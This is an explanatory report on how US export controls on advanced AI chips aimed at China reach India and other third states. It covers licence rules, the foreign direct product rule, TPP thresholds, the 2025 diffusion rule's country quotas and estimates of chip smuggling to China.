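# How US AI chip export controls aimed at China affect India and other third states

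## How can a US rule aimed at China govern a chip sale to India?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to keep them from China. To stop Chinese companies from getting the chips, or the computing power they provide, through other countries, it has also imposed or threatened limits on India, the Gulf monarchies, several members of the European Union and much of Southeast Asia, although they were not the target. A third state is a country that is neither the United States nor the target of the control. A spillover is any limit, cost or policy change that a control aimed at China causes for a third state.

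A US rule aimed at China can govern a chip shipment from Taiwan to Mumbai through a few legal mechanisms, most of them older than the AI controls.

### Why chips matter in bulk

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, because these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips in California, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them.

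One chip on its own has little strategic value. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running huge amounts of data through it, which takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over thousands of chips wired together in a data centre. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), US officials began in January 2025 to treat a model as advanced enough to control once its training reached 10^26 operations. A single H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs just under 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second at its theoretical peak, so it would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Twenty thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would need about five months. Answering one user's question with a finished model takes far less work, but a popular service answers millions of them, so the number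 of chips also limits what its operator can offer.

The US government justifies the controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that models trained on the controlled chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily.

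### The agency and its licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its November 2026 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, ends with a mission statement that joins effective export control to "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". These two aims conflict whenever the customer is a friendly third state, because a US company loses a sale for every chip withheld.

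BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled goods where each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Depending on the item, destination, buyer and use, the regulations may impose a licence requirement, which is the duty to get BIS approval before the item moves.

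When a seller has to apply for a licence, much depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, such as a suspicious buyer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can show why the case should be an exception. Case-by-case review has no default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which changed sellers' chances of approval but still required them to apply.

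Even a presumption of approval is a burden for a third state. The buyer has to explain itself to a foreign government and, as customers in the Gulf found, cannot be sure when its hardware will arrive. That government can also change the presumption later.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The regulations cover more than shipments out of the United States. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another, called a re-export, can also require a licence. So can a transfer within a foreign country, such as a data centre in Malaysia selling its servers to another company there. A US-made chip therefore stays under US rules after the first sale, whoever owns it.

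This would not get far with AI chips if it applied only to goods made in America, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule fills the gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the version of November 2024, a foreign-made chip comes under US jurisdiction if it passes three tests:

1. It is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, or it comes out of a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such US technology. Testing equipment counts.
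2. It matches one of the listed classifications, such as 3A090.
3. The seller knows that it is going to a covered country or a covered buyer.

Nvidia designed the H100 with US technology, and TSMC makes it on lines that include US equipment, so the chip easily meets the first two tests even if it never enters the United States. Few advanced chips anywhere would fail them. A chip that meets all three tests is subject to US rules, but whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer.

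BIS has changed the third test repeatedly. In October 2022 the covered destinations were China and Macau, and in October 2023 BIS added several dozen countries. In January 2025 it dropped the geographical limit, so that a listed chip made with US technology was subject to US rules wherever it was going, as the law firm Covington explained that month. That change was part of the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule when it formally withdrew most of the rest of the scheme in November 2026. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Mumbai is therefore within US jurisdiction today, even where the sale needs no licence.

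The US claims more authority over foreign sales than it can easily enforce. A foreign company that ignores a licence requirement risks penalties and a place on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blacklist of organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. But BIS has few ways to monitor what happens inside another country, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought that its use of foreign direct product rules had arguably gone far beyond its ability to enforce them abroad. One company or trade body that commented on the 2022 controls warned that smaller firms and foreign multinationals, unable to understand the text, would "over-comply" and refuse lawful business. BIS rejected the idea that only a few experts could understand its rules, though it did simplify them. If the warning was right, the controls also affect some buyers whom no rule covers.

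BIS sorts countries into groups to decide which destinations need a licence. Group A lists partners. Some of its columns show membership of the international bodies that coordinate export controls, and two others, A:5 and A:6, list countries that get easier treatment. Group D lists countries of concern in five categories: national security (D:1), nuclear matters (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5. A country can appear in both Group A and Group D. Most of these lists served other purposes long before AI chips became a concern.

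The last device is a licence requirement that, since October 2023, has covered sales of advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It therefore treats a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Bengaluru as a Chinese buyer. BIS added the rule because it expected Chinese companies to set up servers in other countries and keep training their models there.

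In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), until November 2026 US export controls did not stop a data centre from giving a customer remote access to chips that would have required a licence to ship to that customer. An Indian or Malaysian operator could buy chips lawfully and rent them to a company in Beijing. Much of the later pressure on third states stems from this opinion.

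### Measuring computing power

BIS needs a number that tells it which chips to control and how much computing power a shipment contains. Since October 2023 it has used total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third), in trillions per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations, so in practice the result is the data sheet's figure in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed.

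Nvidia's specifications for the H100 version built for large servers list 1,979 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The result is the same at eight bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The newer B200, as sold on Nvidia's eight-chip server boards, performs about 2,250 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so one B200 counts as nearly 2.3 H100s.

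For a shipment of many chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells applicants to add up the TPP of each one. Dividing the total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture. For example, the November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. The unit is rough because it measures only arithmetic. Two chips with the same TPP can differ considerably in memory and in how fast they exchange data with other chips, both of which affect performance in practice.

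A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the control, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test is meant to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

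### From China to several dozen countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the AI chip controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022. Gibson Dunn describes it as a "chokepoint" strategy, in which BIS restricted China's access to the parts of the semiconductor industry where the United States and its allies held a large lead (chips, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines and design software). The rule required a licence to export AI chips to China and Macau, but added no licence requirement for other destinations, such as Saudi Arabia or Pakistan.

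A year later BIS concluded that the rules had gaps, some of them technical. The 2022 threshold combined computing speed with the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others, and Nvidia had released versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test and adopted TPP, reasoning that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced models with military applications.

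The other gaps in the rules were geographical. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The requirement covered the Gulf states, Egypt, Pakistan, Vietnam and most of Central Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk of diversion to China, in which chips move from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. It set a presumption of denial for China and the rest of D:5, and a presumption of approval for the newly covered countries outside D:5, unless the buyer had a parent company from China or another D:5 country.

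The choice of countries is open to question because BIS used existing lists, drawn up for missile proliferation and other security concerns, as a stand-in for the risk of diversion. It did not publish a ranking of countries by how many chips had been diverted through them. Saudi Arabia came under an AI chip control because it was marked in the missile column. Israel was marked there too, but was exempt because it also belonged to A:6. Singapore and Malaysia, both large trading hubs for electronics, were not covered because they were in no D group.

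### India, Pakistan and the Gulf at the end of 2024

The official chart for this period is the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Together with the October 2023 rule, it determined what a seller of H100s had to do. The table assumes a locally owned buyer that is not on the Entity List.

| Country | Country groups | Licence needed for H100s? | Default on an application |
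|---|---|---|---|
| India | A:1, A:2, A:3, A:5 | No | None |
| Pakistan | D:2, D:3, D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | D:3, D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| China | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Yes | Denial |

India was in no D group at all. Its A:5 status put it in the same column as Germany, Japan and Australia, and the one partner column of importance that it lacked was A:4, for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An Indian company could buy as many H100s as it could pay for. (The UAE has since moved as well: by August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had taken it out of the D table and entered it in the A table.)

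India took two decades to reach that position. In 1998, after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put organisations from both countries on the Entity List. In January 2011, BIS removed nine Indian organisations from that list, took India out of D:2, D:3 and D:4, and placed it in A:2, the column for the missile technology regime. Pakistan was still in all three D columns that November, as BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) shows, and remains in them today.

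The United States recognised India as a Major Defense Partner in 2016. In 2018, after India had joined two more export control regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its regulations accordingly. According to Export Compliance Training Institute's *India Is Movin On Up*, BIS moved India into Country Group A:5 and removed one of the national security licence requirements that had applied to it, so many goods could be shipped there without a licence. In January 2025, the diffusion rule placed India in the same middle tier as Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

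## What did the 2025 diffusion rule allow the countries in the middle?

The diffusion rule imposed a quota on Indian buyers, who had previously faced no limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued a week before President Biden left office, required a licence to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world. BIS narrowed this requirement with exceptions, approved-customer schemes and allocations, which were much more generous for close allies than for most other countries.

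The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but sellers did not have to comply until 15 May, and data centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of its security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS also told its officials not to enforce it, so the quotas never stopped a sale. The quotas remain the most detailed plan any US government has published for rationing computing power by country.

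The numbers below come from the rule as published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Summaries from the time, including the White House's, differ from that text on several points.

### Who was in which group

The favoured group, usually called Tier 1, consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use there almost freely. A buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough chips to train a frontier model. Once a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100-equivalents), the seller also had to send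 the certificate to BIS.

An Indian company could not use this exception by putting its servers in Frankfurt, because BIS excluded any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the group.

BIS left its strict rules unchanged for the most restricted countries, which were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defined them by reference to its existing list, which law firms reproduced differently. Gibson Dunn included Burma and Cyprus, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* left both out and added Nicaragua. The two firms agreed on the other 21 countries. The discrepancy over Cyprus is the most awkward because Cyprus is a member of the European Union.

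Every other country fell into the middle tier, or Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same class as Yemen. The tier also included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Malaysia and Indonesia, as well as Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Portugal, which all belong to both NATO and the EU. Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the favoured list, which BIS reserved for countries it judged to have good safeguards against diversion and a suitable AI industry.

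The rule's effect on a middle-tier country depended on the restrictions it had faced before. India had needed no licences, so the rule could only make buying chips harder. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had needed a licence for every H100, so the new exemption for small orders would have spared their buyers some paperwork. CSIS noted this benefit for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, but wrongly suggested that purchases within a country's allocation would also need no licence.

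A middle-tier country had four main routes to the chips:

| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling | In H100-equivalents | Counted against the country allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer from outside the embargoed group | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | About 1,700 a year | No |
| Licensed sales | Buyers without validated status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 with a US agreement | Yes |
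| National validated end user | An operator approved for one country | 633 million TPP per company, rising to 5,064 million | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | An operator from the United States or one of the 18 allies | 7% of its own computing power in any one middle-tier country | Depends on the operator's size | No |

### Small orders

BIS exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer in each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to forward the certificate to BIS. The seller also had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

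The regulation limited each company to 1,700 chips a year, counting all shipments from all sellers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as a limit on "chip orders", which makes it sound as if a company could place repeated orders of 1,700. Subsidiaries did not get separate limits, because BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips. The seller also had to ship directly to the buyer, which ruled out sales through distributors.

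The White House expected this exemption to cover the great majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Exempt orders would not have counted against a country's allocation, and BIS set no national limit on them. Thirty unrelated Indian companies, each buying its full 1,700, would have imported 51,000 H100-equivalents in one year, slightly more than the country's licensed allocation for three years. But none of them alone could have trained a leading model, the activity BIS wanted to control.

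Some chips were exempt from the quotas for other reasons. To protect supply chains, BIS let companies import chips without using up the allocation if they were developing, making or warehousing the hardware and not running it. A separate exception covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Chips below the control threshold did not count either, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gave Nvidia's H20, a weaker relative of the H100, as an example.

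### Licensed sales and the country allocation

A buyer without validated status needed a licence for more than 1,700 H100-equivalents in a year. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips for the buyer's country reached 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100-equivalents. After that it would apply a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn's summary instead describes a presumption of denial, which is milder because it allows exceptions.

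The allocation was a single amount for 2025 to 2027. Under the binding text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would add up the computing power licensed to each country cumulatively from 2025. The explanatory part of the official document is inconsistent. In one place, BIS wrote that it would add up the computing power licensed "in a given calendar year", which sounds like an annual quota, but elsewhere it called the allocation a maximum for the whole period. A country that used up its 50,000 chips in 2025 would therefore have had to wait until 2028 for more licensed chips, unless BIS changed the rule or raised its allocation.

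Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward a country's allocation. BIS defined the allocation as an installed base, meaning the chips in place at a given time, so a country could import more as chips failed or left the country through resale or relocation.

BIS gave every middle-tier country the same chip allowance. It did not adjust these "uniform default country allocations" for population, the size of the economy or existing data centres. Switzerland, with about nine million people, could license one H100-equivalent for every 180 residents, while India, with over 1.4 billion, could license one for every 28,000 or so.

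Companies in each country would have had to compete for its allocation. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (Sahu and Rao, 2025), an analysis from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, described the licences as first come, first served. BIS required a purchase order or firm contract with each application and planned to limit most licences to one year. Both conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve quota for chips it did not yet intend to buy. BIS also promised a public dashboard showing how much of each country's allocation had been used.

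A government could as much as double its allocation, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House described broader agreements that would also align a country's export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States. The regulation included a list for countries that had given such assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule.

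### National validated end users

Companies planning large data centres could avoid the country allocation by becoming validated end users, operators approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this scheme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it into two versions. The national version was open to operators from anywhere outside the embargoed group, including Indian operators, but each approval covered only one country.

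Each national validated end user had its own ceiling, which rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
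| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These are totals, so a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have added only 20,000 in the following quarter. The White House gave only the last figure, "up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over the next two years", and left out the schedule. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that the H100 belongs to.)

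From the second quarter of 2026, the ceiling for each approved company rose by about 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, which was as much as all of a country's unapproved buyers together were allowed over three years. BIS set no limit on the number of approved companies in a country. The small allocation for unapproved buyers was partly meant to push operators to seek approval, and BIS wrote that it would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions".

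BIS set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind its forecast of the computing clusters needed to train the largest models.

To qualify, an operator had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with a yearly outside audit. It had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips or networking equipment, and report any Chinese ownership stake above a small threshold. It also had to give BIS a list of its customers, allow on-site review of its records, and show how it could prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals sent to them from nearby secure servers. Server rooms could have no windows. A US operator that already served federal agencies would have met many of these conditions, but Sahu and Rao expected smaller Indian operators to struggle with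 them.

It is less clear whether an Indian company could qualify without a deal between New Delhi and Washington. Under one passage in AGORA's copy, the United States "may" seek government assurances before it approves a company. Under a later passage, companies from middle-tier countries are eligible for national status if the two governments have an arrangement, and BIS may revoke that status if either government ends the arrangement. Sahu and Rao thought approval was implausible without an agreement, given how much computing power was involved. On either reading, an Indian company's access depended partly on diplomacy.

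### Universal validated end users

The universal version was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, above all the large US cloud providers. One approval would let such a company build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, with notice to BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. In return it accepted limits on where it put its computing power:

- at most 25 per cent outside the favoured group;
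- at most 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country;
- for US companies, at most 50 per cent outside the United States.

These percentages were shares of the total TPP of all controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. The White House wrote that companies could place "up to 7%" of their capacity "in countries around the world", which a reader could mistake for a limit on all foreign data centres combined.

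According to Gibson Dunn, US export regulations had never before included such a requirement about where a company keeps its equipment. Two of the three limits were close to what companies were already doing. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CSIS estimated that the United States had over half of the world's AI data centre capacity and that the favoured group as a whole had more than three quarters. The 7 per cent limit was more likely to affect plans, especially those of a smaller company that had concentrated on one country. CSIS expected it to affect the US company Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

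Chips that went to either kind of validated end user did not count against the host country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained this with an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC had no validated status, every chip it bought under licence would count against the host country's allocation. Once it had national status, it would have its own allocation, and its purchases would no longer count against the country's.

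### Controls on the models themselves

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's permission. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It would, by default, deny licences to export these weights to companies from the middle tier.

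The restriction also applied to closed models above the threshold that were trained outside the United States. BIS claimed jurisdiction over their weights if developers had used controlled chips, which in practice nearly all had. An Indian company that trained such a model in India on Nvidia chips would have needed US permission to send the weights abroad.

The rule exempted published model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The effective threshold for controls would therefore have risen whenever someone published a better open model.

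The 50,000 cap alone would not have kept a country below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would reach it in about two months, and a national validated end user could have had twice as many chips by the end of 2025. BIS therefore also required validated end users to get its permission before training a controlled model in a middle-tier country or renting chips to a middle-tier company for that purpose. They could fine-tune a controlled model (train it further for a particular use) without permission if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

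BIS added no restriction on access to finished models over the internet, so an Indian company could still have used the most advanced US models. A US cloud company could also have stored those models' weights in a secure data centre in Mumbai, because the exception for weights depended on the nationality of the company that held them.

### A worked example for India

Under the rule, for example, a research institute in Pune that wanted 1,500 H100s in 2025 would not need a licence, because its order would be under the small-order limit. The order also would not count against India's allocation.

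Two medium-sized cloud companies then apply for 20,000 chips each. Both get licences, and together they use 632 million of India's 790 million TPP. A third company that wants 20,000 can either take the remaining 10,000 or wait for New Delhi to negotiate a higher allocation. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a large buyer in this position could instead work with a universal validated end user or apply for national status.

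The 50,000 figure thus limited only one route to the chips. If the third company gained national status, it could own 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, and a competitor with the same status could own another 320,000. Sahu and Rao listed another possible route, a validated end user scheme from 2007 that BIS had opened only to India and China, but they found it unclear how that scheme would fit with the new quotas.

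The number of chips the allocation would cover also depended on the model, because BIS measured the allocation in TPP. One B200 counts as nearly 2.3 H100s, so 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 B200s. CSIS calculated that it would cover 13,193 units of the GB300, a later Nvidia product, which implies about 60,000 TPP each.

A lower figure than 22,000 circulated in India. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty 2025), a report on a meeting that Carnegie India held in April 2025, cited an executive of a US semiconductor company who expected the limit to take effect at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. Dividing 790 million by 17,000 gives a TPP of about 46,500 per chip, or 2.9 H100s, which lies between the B200 and the GB300. The executive may have counted each new chip as three H100s, which would turn a limit of 50,000 H100s into 16,667 chips. Alternatively, the executive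 may have assumed an order with equal numbers of B200s and GB300s, which would reach the limit at about 16,500 chips. Both explanations are guesses, because the report does not name the chip.

The cap would have become more restrictive with each generation of hardware, as CSIS inferred from the falling numbers, but only relative to everyone else's computing power. By BIS's measure, 22,000 B200s do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so India would not have lost computing power by buying the newer chip. (It could lose some if a chip's highest TPP, the one BIS counted, came from very low-precision arithmetic that the buyer did not use.) But BIS let the ceiling for each national validated end user rise eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, to keep pace with the growth it expected in the largest clusters, while the country allocation stayed the same.

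A US cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put at most 250,000 in the middle tier, including no more than 70,000 in India, or about 30,700 B200s. India's share would have exceeded the country's whole licensed allocation without counting against it. Three US companies of this size could have brought 210,000 H100-equivalents into India, but they would have owned the chips, and Indian customers could only have rented them.

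If the company also put 70,000 in Malaysia and 70,000 in the UAE, it would have 40,000 left for the rest of the middle tier. Once it reached the limit in India, it could add only one chip there for about every 13 it added elsewhere, so putting 100,000 in India would require a worldwide total of about 1.43 million. A company a fifth of the size could put only 14,000 H100-equivalents in India, regardless of demand. Chaudhuri and Mohanty's executive was worried about this limit too, particularly for US cloud companies that already had a large presence in the country.

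## Why were countries other than China put under limits?

US officials and outside analysts gave five reasons for extending chip controls to third states. Three concern China: smugglers could send chips there through other countries, Chinese companies could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres. The other two concern the third states. The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries, and to use access to chips to bring other governments' export policies closer to its own.

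The difference matters to a country like India. If Washington is worried about diversion, India can use customs checks and audits to show that its chips have not been diverted. Audits would not help if Washington does not want the largest clusters in India, even under honest operators. The diffusion rule rested on all five reasons, so even strong evidence of smuggling could justify only part of it.

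### How many chips have smugglers sent to China?

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and is 13 times what the diffusion rule would have let a middle-tier country license over three years.

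Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. For the export end, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which covered allegedly diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. It lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

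Epoch AI estimated the Chinese end by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After it added an allowance for buyers who bypass such sellers, its median estimate was about 700,000 chips. It then combined this with its estimate from the export end, which it weighted more heavily because indictments contain specific quantities.

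The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed 10 to 80 per cent, with a middle guess of 25 per cent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the data centre company Megaspeed, which account for about 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. No court had ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published.

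Two earlier estimates are similar in size to Epoch AI's. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS's press release gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the Chinese side of its estimate.

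I would still treat large-scale smuggling as established.

In the Supermicro case alone, US prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's table, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. But most of this evidence is newer than the diffusion rule. When BIS wrote the rule, newspaper investigations had found dozens of Chinese sellers, and Commerce Department investigators had begun examining Megaspeed, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Supermicro indictment and the reports of Megaspeed's missing chips came later.

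### The main cases

Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a US company, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to an outside company that could not have stored or used so many. According to the indictment, brokers then moved most of the servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole case involved computing power equivalent to about 141,000 H100 chips.

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, runs data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors were mostly newer chips, with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, but the gap does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

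The legal status of the case is unclear. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation and that, according to US authorities, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. However, Public Trust Tracker, updated on 1 December, said that the department had not confirmed an investigation and that there were no public charges. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry and says the allegations are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

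In November 2026, Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned after revelations of an affair raised security concerns. The affair was with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS issued its rule on remote access within days.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers went on to Malaysia, and officials valued them at about $390 million. Two entries in Epoch AI's table appear to cover the same case, and together they total that amount and about 15,600 H100s. Singapore used its own fraud law because it does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

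The best-known Indian case involved Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, using trade records, that a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. Servers of that model hold eight processors each, so the shipments could have included almost 8,900 AI chips. India has not joined Western sanctions on Russia, but US rules required a licence to re-export such chips to Russia.

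The report appeared less than three months before BIS placed India in the middle tier. It gave US officials a reason to doubt that chips sold freely to India would stay there, but it is not clear that it influenced the decision. The White House did not mention the report in its summary of the rule, and CSIS attributed India's position to its history of nonalignment. CSIS believed that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the middle tier because they were outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements, and that diversion was the main concern in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe.

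These cases are better evidence for controls on some buyers and routes than for equal quotas on over a hundred countries. Without validated status, Megaspeed could not have imported 136,000 processors into a country limited by quota to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. But the same quota would have applied to Switzerland and Portugal, which do not appear in any of the cases above, and the Supermicro case began with employees of a US company.

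### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The argument about foreign subsidiaries is sound, but BIS had already acted on it in 2023 by requiring licences for exports to buyers with Chinese parent companies. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

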